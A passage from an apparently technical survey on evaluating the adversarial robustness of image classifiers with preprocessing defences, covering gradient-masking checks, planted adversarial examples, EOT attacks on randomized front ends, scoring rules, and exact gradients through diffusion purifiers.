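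The end of the curve provides a fixed target. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so none is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every test image into the same plain grey picture, which carries no information about the original. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the pipeline gives the grey picture label c with probability p_c. Its expected accuracy on these pictures is

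$$\sum_{c=1}^{10}\frac{1}{10}\,p_c=\frac{1}{10}.$$

This holds for any front end, random or not, because the front end receives the same grey picture every time. Robust accuracy at this budget can therefore be at most 10%, the level of guessing. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so a deterministic pipeline must have 0% accuracy unless it gives every image the same label. With the front ends of Boytsov and colleagues, accuracy fell slowly as ε grew and was still above zero at ε = 1.

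The shape of the curve before that point is also informative, though there is no agreed threshold for what counts as suspicious. In Gomes's table, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by 28 points for the adversarially trained network, 6 for Feature Scatter and 3.5 for Adversarial Interpolation. The curve of an ordinary adversarially trained network is a good reference, and a much slower decline in a pipeline's accuracy is reason to suspect hidden gradients.

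Feature Scatter's accuracy fell to 0% when the perturbation size was unlimited, so it passed the endpoint test. PGD had still overestimated its accuracy at 8/255, which can happen because gradients can be misleading close to an image but useful further away.

The endpoint test can also report faults that are hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues run an unlimited attack on ten images and report a fault if it fails on even one. The attack failed on at least one image for all six published robust models they tested, and on three to five images for most of them, so they concluded that the evaluations were unreliable. Gomes also tested one of the six, a network trained with extra unlabelled data, and unlimited PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. The fault reported for that model therefore probably lay in how Pintor and colleagues' attack behaved at an unusual budget. It is worth fixing, but it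 does not prove that the figure at 8/255 is wrong.

### Plots and measurements of the loss

Plotting the loss can show why a gradient attack fails. The study of the ensemble of internal layers measured the loss on a grid spanned by two directions from an image, one towards a known adversarial example and the other chosen at random at a right angle to it. The surface was covered in sharp spikes. Fixing the random noise made it much smoother, though a local minimum remained, and averaging over many noise draws also removed most of the spikes. The plots suggested that randomness was the main obstacle to the attack and that averaging could reduce it.

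Gomes used a simpler plot, which shows the loss along a straight line from the image in the direction of the gradient. The loss rises quickly and stays high for an undefended network, and rises much less for a robust one. For a network with masked gradients, it rises sharply near the image and then drops, so a step the size of the full perturbation budget overshoots the peak.

Pintor and colleagues turn the idea into a number. They draw 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image and compute

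$$V=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,$$

where L₀ is the loss at the image and L_i is the loss at the i-th point. They cap V at 1 and treat 10% or more as a sign of noisy gradients. Because L₀ is in the denominator, a confident and correct prediction, for which the loss is almost zero, can produce a large V from a trivial change.

A plot covers only two directions out of thousands, and the more useful one requires already having an adversarial example. A smooth plot is therefore weak evidence against masking, and so are gradients of a normal size. *DRIFT* (2025) argues against masking because its gradients neither vanish nor explode and agree with finite differences. But the front ends of Boytsov and colleagues had no obvious numerical anomalies either. The largest finite-difference step in *DRIFT* has an ℓ2 length of 0.01, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on a typical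 ImageNet input allows an ℓ2 change of about 6. Agreement over such a short distance shows only that the software computes the gradient correctly.

How gradients look can also be misleading. An unlimited attack on the ensemble of internal layers, starting from a blank image, produced pictures with recognisable features of the target class. Robust networks often behave this way, and the designers presented the result as evidence of robustness, but the defence turned out to have very little.

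### Passing the whole checklist

The absence of these signs does not prove that a defense's gradients are sound, though many designers have treated it as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network at a strength learned during adversarial training. Its designers reported none of the four signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, nor a fifth, an attack success rate that fails to grow with the budget.

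Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them with 10-step PGD and five restarts. They repeated the attack on the noisy networks, this time averaging each gradient over 25 random runs (EOT). The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 with one version of the noise.

| Budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
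| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

At 4/255, the noise appeared to add almost 10 points of robustness, but under the better attack it removed more than 6. They relied on the original paper's claim that the method passes the checklist and did not repeat the tests on their own networks. The comparison is still a warning that the checklist can miss an error of a few points, which is often all that separates a new defence from an old one. The checklist is best at finding cases like that of Boytsov and colleagues, where almost the entire robustness figure is false. These networks had real robustness from adversarial training, and masking only inflated it.

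Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but concede that some cases may still go undetected. Athalye and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own list, and Carlini and colleagues describe their much longer one as "neither necessary nor sufficient". However, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that an automatic screen combining three signals, including the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, detects masking better than any one of them alone.

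### Planting adversarial examples

All of these tests look for indirect signs of hidden gradients. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly. They alter the defended model so that every test image has at least one adversarial example within the budget, then run the original attack. If the attack cannot find these examples, its failure on the unaltered model is not evidence of robustness.

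For a pipeline, the test on one image x works as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the budget around x, and at least one point on its edge.
2. Run all of them through the front end and every layer of the classifier except the last, and record the output.
3. Train a new last layer that gives x and the inner points one label and the edge points another. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
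4. Attack the new two-label model, starting from x. Each edge point is now an adversarial example.
5. Run a random search with about as many queries, to see how hard the task was.

The front end and almost all of the classifier are unchanged, so anything in them that obstructs the gradient still obstructs it. The evaluator rescales the new layer to match the original range of scores, because some attacks fail when scores are very large or very small.

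The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences that stronger attacks have since weakened considerably, and 11 of the evaluations failed. In one, which scored 0.04, the evaluators had left batch normalisation in training mode. Correcting this and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The evaluation of the ensemble of internal layers also failed, with a score of 0.60.

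#### Setting the difficulty

The test is uninformative if it is so easy that every attack passes or so hard that good attacks fail. Adding inner points makes it harder, while adding edge points or moving the decision boundary away from them makes it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. The evaluator then compares the attack's score with that of random search. If random search does nearly as well, passing the test is not evidence that the attack is strong.

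Three attacks on one defence left real robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test became harder, the first two attacks began to fail while the third kept a perfect score, so at a suitable difficulty the test can rank attacks as well as reject the worst.

#### What a pass leaves open

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this because the altered model labels every starting image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time and the researchers could not make the task harder. Four other attacks scored below 0.95, yet each broke the defence it targeted. A low score discredits a claim of robustness, but it doesn't invalidate a successful attack.

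If a purifier sends the inner and edge points to nearly the same output, no new last layer can separate them and the evaluator has to skip the image. The test may therefore leave out the images on which the purifier works best. If the purifier is random, an edge point may be adversarial in one run and not in the next, so the evaluator should check how reliably the planted examples work before concluding that the attack is weak. Planted examples also lie in random directions, and an attack that finds them could still miss real adversarial examples that are harder to reach.

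Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant examples in the training data to find weak points in the defence. They give about 1% of the training images a wrong label, train the defence, and measure how often a small perturbation restores the correct label. On one adversarially trained network, this worked for 91.10% of the images whose wrong label the network had learned, while the ordinary attack success rate was 36.82%. The method does not test whether the attack itself is effective. They leave purifiers to future work.

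### An order for a limited budget

The tests that need the least computation should come first, since finding a fault on ten images can prevent a wasted run on a thousand. Pintor and colleagues also work this way. They check the gradients on a small sample, run the attack, and only then look for faults in the search. A small sample is enough to catch serious problems. If an attack fails on 30% of all images, the chance of seeing no failure in a sample of ten is below 3%.

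For a pipeline, a sensible order is:

1. On ten images, check that the gradient is neither zero nor undefined, compare it with finite differences at several step sizes, and measure how much the loss varies nearby. Fix the random draws if the front end uses any.
2. On the same images, run PGD with budgets of 0.5 and 1. Repair the attack if accuracy stays well above the level of guessing.
3. On about 100 images, attack the classifier alone and score the results on the pipeline, then run BPDA with the identity. Neither requires backpropagation through the front end, and together they would have exposed the denoiser of Boytsov and colleagues.
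4. On the same 100 images, run end-to-end PGD with two losses and several restarts. Include a one-step attack, and double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
5. Run the planted-example test with exactly the attack and settings that will produce the final figure.
6. Run Square or SPSA on the images that have survived so far. Square's usual 5,000 queries take 50 times as many forward runs of the front end as 100 PGD steps, so there is no point in spending them on images that another attack has already fooled.
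7. Measure accuracy at a few more budgets, and use loss plots to investigate anything that still looks odd. Random sampling can come last, because it is the least likely to find something new.

If any test reveals a stronger attack, the evaluator repeats the comparisons with that attack as the new standard. If the gradient-free attack in step 6 fails on all of 60 surviving images, up to about 5% of such images could still be vulnerable to it. Running the full test set is worth the computation only after the order of the attacks makes sense.

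## Attacking and scoring front ends that use randomness

A randomized front end makes PGD harder to run because the gradient changes from run to run. It also makes the result harder to define, because the pipeline may label the same attacked image correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next.

### Averaging the gradient

Let θ stand for the random values that the front end draws, such as noise or a crop position, and let $g_\theta$ be the front end with those values fixed. A white-box attacker cannot predict θ, so Athalye and colleagues look for an image with a high average loss:

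$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(f(g_\theta(x')),y)\big].$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m runs:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(f(g_\theta(x')),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_{x'}L(f(g_{\theta_j}(x')),y).$$

This is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). One PGD step becomes:

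```
total = 0
repeat m times:
    draw new random values θ
    total = total + gradient of L(f(g_θ(x')), y)
                    with respect to x'
x' = project(x' + α · sign(total / m))
```

The attack needs new random draws at every step. If it reuses the same few, it may find an image that fools the pipeline only for those draws.

### How many runs to average

Averaging the gradient over m runs divides its random error by √m. If one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation ten times its mean, the sign of the average is wrong 46% of the time with one run, 38% with 10, 29% with 30 and 16% with 100.

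Taking more steps can help about as much as using more runs per step, because errors from different steps partly cancel. With 100 gradient computations, the attacker could take 100 steps with one run each or 10 steps with ten runs each. If we ignore the limits of the perturbation budget, the pixel ends up on the correct side of its starting point a little under 80% of the time in both cases. The 100-step attack needs smaller steps so that noisy movements don't use up the perturbation budget.

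Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared taking more attack steps with averaging gradients over more runs per step in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They first tested a defence that rotates each ImageNet image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, both 50 steps with one run each and 10 steps with five runs each succeeded on every image. Averaging helped when the defence was more random. Against strong Gaussian noise, a targeted attack with 1,000 gradient computations succeeded on 40.3% of images with ten runs per step and 34.8% with one.

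Published evaluations differ widely in the number of runs. Athalye and colleagues found 10 sufficient against a defence that randomly switches off neurons, and Du and colleagues used 20 against purifiers. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) used up to 128 on CIFAR-10 in *DiffBreak*. They argue that earlier evaluations used too few runs because standard attack code processed them one at a time. They processed the runs in parallel, which is faster.

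An evaluator can check the choice of m on a few images by computing the averaged gradient twice, with separate draws. If the two estimates agree on the sign of little more than half the pixels, they are mostly noise. The final test is to double m, keep the number of steps the same, and see whether robust accuracy falls. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on three diffusion purifiers. Going from 5 runs to 10 lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 7.5 points, and going from 10 to 20 lowered it by at most another 1.4.

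Averaging gradients over many runs reduces random error but cannot correct an error that recurs in every run. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies many image transformations in random order. Its designers attacked it with approximate gradients and reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that this approximation made BaRT look more robust than it was, and used exact gradients of the transformations for a stronger attack.

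### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known defence that EOT overturned. Its front end resizes an ImageNet image 299 pixels wide to a random width r between 299 and 330, places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, and fills the rest with zeros. An image of width r fits in (332 − r)² positions, which gives 12,528 patterns over all the sizes. The classifier needs no retraining, and accuracy on clean images falls by less than three percentage points.

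Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all the patterns at once, but called it "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. Instead, they tested three weaker attackers on 5,000 images that all their classifiers labelled correctly. One attacker did not know about the front end, one assumed a single fixed pattern, and one used a small fixed set of patterns. With Inception v3 as the classifier, an iterative attack that ignored the front end reduced the bare classifier's accuracy to 0%, but the pipeline still labelled 96.9% of the same attacked images correctly. Their strongest attack reduced the pipeline's accuracy to 32.8%.

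An attacker can use a random sample of the patterns. Many patterns differ only by a shift of a pixel or two, so an image that fools the sample will usually fool the rest. Athalye and colleagues applied EOT at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. They counted an image as fooled only if the pipeline mislabelled it in all 10 runs, so luck cannot explain the result. They believed the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns.

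Random resizing and padding barely obstructed PGD as long as the attacker drew a new pattern at each step, so the attack did not need EOT. Athalye and colleagues had used EOT with 30 patterns at each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradient computations per image. Gao and colleagues drew one new pattern per step and still fooled the classifier on every image after 200 steps. They also reran the EOT attacks on four other defences with a single run per step, and success rates stayed above 96%.

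### Ways to score a random pipeline

Once the attack produces an image, the evaluator has to decide what counts as labelling it correctly. Let p be the probability that one run gives the correct label. The table shows the common scores for a set of images that all have p = 0.9.

| Score | What counts as correct | Result at p = 0.9 | System it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run | One run gives the correct label | 90%, give or take chance | One run per image and one attempt |
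| Average | The share of correct labels over N runs of each image | 90% | The same, measured more precisely |
| Worst-of-10 | All 10 runs give the correct label | 35% | One run per submission and up to 10 attempts |
| Majority vote of 10 | The correct label is the most common | Over 99.8% | A system that runs 10 times and votes |

The last two scores differ widely because they measure the chances of different events. If each run errs with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of 10 runs errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance that six or more err is only about 0.015%, and the chance of a five–five split is about 0.15%.

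Voting over many runs makes the more likely outcome more certain, so it can hurt the defender as well as help. If each run is wrong with probability 0.6, a single run is right 40% of the time, but a vote over many runs is almost always wrong. Du and colleagues observed both effects on one diffusion purifier when they replaced single runs with a combination of 50. Robust accuracy fell from 43.53% to 41.76% under a strong ℓ∞ attack and rose from 70.00% to 77.65% under a weaker ℓ2 attack.

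The other scores therefore cannot be calculated from the average alone. Suppose one pipeline labels each attacked image correctly in 60% of runs, and another labels the same 60% of images correctly in every run and always mislabels the rest. Both have an average robust accuracy of 60%. The first scores 0.6% under worst-of-10 and close to 100% under a vote over many runs, while the second scores 60% under both.

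#### Averaging the outputs

A system can also average the classifier's scores before choosing a label:

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[f(g_\theta(x))\big],$$

where the label is the class with the highest average score. Du and colleagues treat F as the classifier under test and approximate it with 50 runs. With enough runs, it gives almost the same answer every time, so the evaluator can treat the pipeline as if it had no randomness.

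Averaging scores and voting can give different labels. If six runs favour the correct label by a margin of 1 and four favour the same wrong label by a margin of 5, voting picks the correct label but averaging picks the wrong one. More importantly, a system that purifies each image once is not the classifier F. A 50-run figure describes a deployed system only if that system purifies each image 50 times. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both single-run and 50-run results.

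The number of runs needed for a vote depends on how much the labels vary between runs. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* suggests one run for defences with little randomness, 30 for random cropping and at least 500 for the most random defences. It also describes a system that gives no answer unless all runs agree, but rejects this as too strict even for clean images.

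#### Matching the attack to the score

EOT looks for an image with a high average loss, which suits the average score but not necessarily the others. To beat a worst-of-10 score, the attacker only needs an image that fools the model in one of the ten runs. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging can prevent the attack from finding such an image. Suppose half the runs fail when a pixel gets brighter and the other half when it gets darker. The two gradients can cancel, and PGD then leaves the pixel unchanged, although changing it in either direction would fool half the runs. DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of runs that share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight.

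Kassis and colleagues dispute DiffHammer's benefit. They corrected errors in the earlier gradient code, then compared DiffHammer with ordinary AutoAttack on two diffusion purifiers. Under majority vote, DiffHammer fooled only 3 more of 256 images on one purifier and did clearly worse on the other. Under worst-of-10, it fooled 18 more images on the first purifier. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this size to chance, but 18 images is rather a lot to explain that way, and worst-of-10 is the score on which attacking a subset of runs should help most. An evaluator who reports worst-of-N would do well to try both attacks.

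### Whether the attacker can try again

Lucas and colleagues proposed fixing the seed partly because an attacker can keep resubmitting the same image until the pipeline mislabels it. They named this risk the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker needs to know only whether an attempt worked. If a random pipeline labels the image correctly with probability $p$ on each submission, it labels all N submissions correctly with probability $p^N$, which shrinks as N grows.

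They tested this on a classifier that adds noise to 100 copies of each image and takes a vote. Even with that many copies, the random version was less robust to repeated attempts than the fixed one. In a separate test on an energy-based purifier, PGD was about equally successful against the random and fixed versions. In a defence like this, randomness mainly gives a persistent attacker more chances. But a fixed seed protects only against exact repeats, so an attacker can still submit many slightly different images.

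Wang and colleagues applied the argument to diffusion purifiers, giving login as an example of a task where an attacker needs only one success. They advise testing each image at least as many times as an attacker could submit it, because fewer runs tend to overestimate robustness. With one purifier, 46.3% of attacked images received both right and wrong labels over 10 runs. Testing each image only once overstated robustness to 10 attempts by 17.9 percentage points.

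Worst-of-N also counts errors that occur without an attack. The same purifier labelled 90.98% of clean images correctly on average, but only 76.56% correctly in all 10 runs. A worst-of-10 figure for attacked images should therefore be compared with a worst-of-10 figure for clean ones, so that errors that would have happened anyway are not attributed to the attack.

Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often don't limit attempts. If an image has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who submits it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They conclude that purifying once is safe only if the chance of an error is negligible, and recommend that the deployed system take a majority vote. In one of their tests, accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.19% with worst-of-10 scoring and 39.45% with a majority vote.

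They also reject the average score because they say a few fragile images can dominate it. This objection is weak, since each image counts equally and can change the average by no more than its own share. However, the average does not distinguish a pipeline that sometimes fails on every image from one that always fails on some images.

### Lucky errors during the attack

Du and colleagues worry, conversely, that evaluators exaggerate the attack's success. Some attacks test the pipeline at every step and stop at the first error, which may have occurred only by chance. In an example the researchers plotted, the loss at the first error was much lower than at later steps, so the pipeline could easily label the same image correctly on another run.

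Kassis and colleagues test 10 runs at each of up to 100 steps and count any error as a success, which gives the attack up to 1,000 chances to succeed. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, an attack with no effect would still appear to succeed on 63% of images after 1,000 runs. DiffHammer tests each step with new random draws but then keeps the lowest score over all steps, which also favours lucky draws.

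Du and colleagues avoid this by separating the attack from the scoring. When the attack ends, they save either the last image or the one with the highest loss, and run it through the pipeline again with new random draws. They applied this to an earlier attack, DiffAttack, whose designers had reported 46.88% robust accuracy for one purifier. On Du and colleagues' own images, accuracy was 55.49% with one new run per image and 61.57% with 50. The difference in images may account for part of the increase.

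These positions can be reconciled. Resubmission is a real risk, but only attempts against the deployed system count. An error during an attack on the attacker's own copy is not a successful attempt, because the deployed system will make a new random draw. An evaluator can save the final image, run it again N times with new draws, and apply the worst-of-N rule to those runs alone. The score then accounts for repeated submissions but excludes errors that occurred by chance during the search.

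The result at the first error applies to an attacker who optimises the image while querying the live system at every step. N should then be the total number of queries, so a result that allows 1,000 queries should not be called worst-of-10.

### How much the score varies between trials

Du and colleagues measured how much a randomized purifier's score can change by chance. They attacked the same 60 CIFAR-10 images in three trials, with 20 EOT runs per step, then scored the saved images with different numbers of runs.

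| Trial | 1 run per image | 30 runs per image | 50 runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 55.00% | 55.00% |
| 2 | 56.67% | 58.33% | 56.67% |
| 3 | 58.33% | 60.00% | 58.33% |
| Mean | 54.44% | 57.78% | 56.67% |
| Standard deviation | 5.36 points | 2.55 points | 1.67 points |

With single runs, robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33%, a difference of six images, which could easily change how two defences rank. Using 50 runs cut the standard deviation by more than two-thirds. Three trials are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but a decline is expected because more runs make each image's result more stable.

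More runs do not reduce the sampling error from using only 60 images. Borderline images also remain unstable after many runs. For example, an image with p = 0.55 would still lose about one in five 50-run votes.

The extra runs take little time compared with the attack, because scoring needs no gradients. For an energy-based purifier, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per image to rescore saved images and 13 minutes for the standard evaluation. Saving the attacked images also lets other researchers apply a different score without repeating the attack.

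### The limits of random preprocessing

Gao and colleagues argue that making a front end's transformations random enough to hinder EOT can also weaken the protection they provide. Strong transformations confuse the classifier on clean images, so designers usually retrain it on transformed images. The classifier then becomes invariant to the transformation, meaning that it gives an image the same label with or without the transformation. A transformation that no longer affects the label cannot provide much protection.

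They illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem. Inputs come from two equally common classes, centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses the sign of the input. The attacker can move an input by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and retraining moves the threshold from 0 to 1 to compensate. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

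| Version | Clean accuracy | Share of correctly labelled inputs that survive the attack | Robust accuracy over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random addition | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random addition, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| The same, with a vote over many runs | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues use the third column as their measure. By that measure, the defence first gains robustness by giving up clean accuracy, then loses that robustness as retraining and voting restore clean accuracy. Robust accuracy over all inputs does not change at this budget. The apparent gain comes entirely from excluding inputs that the classifier already mislabels because of the random addition. This supports their wider conclusion that random preprocessing mostly adds errors and gives the classifier no robustness of its own.

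They found the same pattern on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a version of BaRT that used up to six transformations. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When they replaced BaRT with strong Gaussian noise, targeted attacks almost never worked against the original classifier but worked far more often after retraining.

Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing can hinder an attacker who knows little about it and can send only a few queries. They also do not fully settle whether diffusion purifiers work. The theorem covers a front end that adds random numbers, but a purifier also tries to undo the perturbation, which could protect the classifier even if the noise does not. Testing this requires an accurate gradient through the whole purification process.

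## Computing exact gradients through diffusion purifiers

DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, runs a large neural network 100 times to clean one CIFAR-10 image. Every step is differentiable, so in principle an attacker can run PGD through it as through any other preprocessor. The obstacle is memory, and evaluators have worked around it in different ways, which explains much of their disagreement about how robust diffusion purifiers are.

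### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure first adds noise to the image x in a single calculation:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\xi.$$

Here ξ is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t* rises from 0 to 1. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.063 on that scale, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

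The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps. At each step, the network estimates the remaining noise, and the purifier subtracts part of it and adds some new noise.

Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as t* grows. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) used exact gradients to measure the effect on accuracy in a version with five denoising steps. Raising t* from 0.1 to 0.15 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

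### Why backpropagation runs out of memory

Ordinary backpropagation stores every step's intermediate results, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps on a 40 GB graphics card. Larger images increase memory use further. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2 GB diffusion model for 256 × 256 images that needs up to 25 GB for five steps.

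### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation. Leaving out the random noise, suppose the image changes according to dx/ds = h(x, s), and let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at that moment. Then v obeys a second equation:

$$\frac{dv}{ds}=-\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\top}v.$$

A numerical solver starts from the purified image and the classifier's gradient at that image, then integrates both equations backward to the noisy image. It recomputes the intermediate images, so the program doesn't have to store them.

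The method is exact in continuous time, but a computer takes finite steps, so the recovered images drift away from the ones the purifier actually produced. Suppose each denoising step multiplies a pixel value by 0.9. The solver applies the same rate of change in reverse and multiplies by 1.1, so a step and its reversal give 0.99 of the original value. Over 100 steps, the solver recovers only 37% of the starting value. The network's derivatives depend on the image, so the solver computes them at the wrong images.

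Lee and Kim compared adjoint and exact gradients on a variant of DiffPure that adds no noise while denoising and takes 10 steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Robust accuracy under PGD was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. Du and colleagues later re-evaluated the adjoint attack on DiffPure itself, using 100 images and 50 purification runs for each. Accuracy was 91.67% on attacked images and 93.33% on clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The adjoint attack also took 23 minutes per image, compared with 18 for their exact-gradient attack on the same hardware.

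Designers of new defences still use approximations. *NADD* (2026) acknowledges that adjoint gradients are inexact, but uses an approximation where full gradients are infeasible to compute.

### A shorter purifier as a surrogate

A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Lee and Kim therefore used ordinary backpropagation to compute the attack on a purifier with fewer steps, then tested the resulting images on the full purifier. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, with 200 attack steps and 20 EOT runs per step.

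| Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |

The surrogate needs enough steps to behave like the real purifier, but even a poor one did better than the adjoint method. In later comparisons, measured robustness was still several percentage points higher with the surrogate than with exact gradients. Du and colleagues measured 50.59% with the surrogate and 41.76% with exact gradients on the same 510 images. Kassis and colleagues measured 43.75% with the surrogate and 39.45% with exact gradients under a majority vote of 10 runs. The surrogate is much faster, at about 4 minutes per image in Du and colleagues' tests, so it is useful for testing settings before a full evaluation.

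A longer denoising process may add little except computation. Li and colleagues attacked versions of DiffPure that add no fresh noise while denoising. Robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with a single step, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. A defender could therefore use a five-step version, which is much easier to evaluate and apparently no weaker. Li and colleagues estimate that their attack on such a purifier takes about as much computation as AutoAttack.

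### Gradient checkpointing

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient without storing the whole computation. Let x₁₀₀ be the noisy image and x₀ the purified one, and let each denoising step compute xₖ₋₁ = D(xₖ, zₖ), where zₖ is that step's random noise. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. Run all 100 steps with gradient tracking off, and save every xₖ and zₖ.
2. Run the classifier on x₀ with tracking on, and compute v₀, the gradient of the loss with respect to x₀.
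3. Load x₁ and z₁, repeat the last denoising step with tracking on, and use the chain rule to turn v₀ into v₁, the gradient with respect to x₁. Discard the step's intermediate results.
4. Repeat this for x₂, x₃ and so on, up to x₁₀₀.
5. Multiply v₁₀₀ by √α(t*), the derivative of the noise-adding formula, to get the gradient with respect to the original pixels.

The chain rule at each step is

$$v_k=\left(\frac{\partial D(x_k,z_k)}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\top}v_{k-1}.$$

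The program never has to build this Jacobian. It can get the same result from an ordinary gradient:

```
for k = 1 to 100:
    x = saved_image[k], with tracking on
    s = sum(D(x, saved_noise[k]) * v)   # v held fixed
    v = gradient of s with respect to x
```

The program holds the intermediate results of only one denoising step at a time, but it has to run every step forward twice. The saved images and noise for all 100 steps take about 2.5 MB for one CIFAR-10 image at single precision. On an energy-based purifier, Du and colleagues found that this method roughly doubled running time but kept memory use constant as the number of steps grew. Beyond 150 steps, ordinary backpropagation no longer fit in their graphics card's memory.

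Checkpointing makes the attack possible, but the attack still takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues used 200 PGD steps, 20 EOT runs per step and 100 denoising steps per run, or 400,000 network evaluations per image, not counting those that checkpointing repeats. DiffPure's robust accuracy under this attack was 45.83%. Doubling the EOT runs gave 45.64% and doubling the PGD steps gave 46.16%, so the attack had probably converged.

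An attack that uses exact gradients can still be weak if it runs too few steps. Li and colleagues cite an earlier checkpointing attack that left accuracy at 53.52%, making it slightly weaker than a surrogate attack that left 51.13%. They attribute this to too few steps or EOT runs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* also used checkpointing, then checked its attack by running it for more steps on 20 web pages. The extra steps lowered accuracy by 2.5 points with one purifier and by 15 with another, so the attack on the second purifier had stopped too early.

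### Faults in checkpointing code

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if each recomputed step matches the original. Kassis and colleagues report that every earlier implementation they examined had faults, which they corrected in their own software, DiffBreak.

The diffusion network takes the current time as an input, which a widely used solver library converts to a different number format. Checkpointing code that ignores this conversion repeats each step at a slightly different time, and the rounding errors accumulate. On one CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's usual setting, the error in the gradient was as large as the correct gradient. With an error that large, PGD follows a direction that has little to do with the pipeline's correct gradient, and the evaluator counts the failed attacks as robustness.

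If a program repeats a purification step to compute the gradient but draws new random numbers, it differentiates a step that the purifier never took. This can misdirect the attack when the purifier makes random choices in comparing the image with the input. It does little harm in DiffPure, because the fresh noise at each step does not depend on the image and so drops out of the derivative.

**Missing guidance gradients.** A guided purifier repeatedly pulls the image back towards the input to preserve its content. The input therefore affects the result through both the noisy starting image and the guidance. Basic checkpointing computes gradients only through the starting image, so the attack cannot exploit the guidance. The guidance is often itself a gradient, and standard software does not differentiate through gradients by default. *TARO* (2026) makes the same point about purifiers that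 run their own optimisation. If the evaluator treats the inner gradient as a constant, the attack loses a second-derivative term and is no longer truly white-box.

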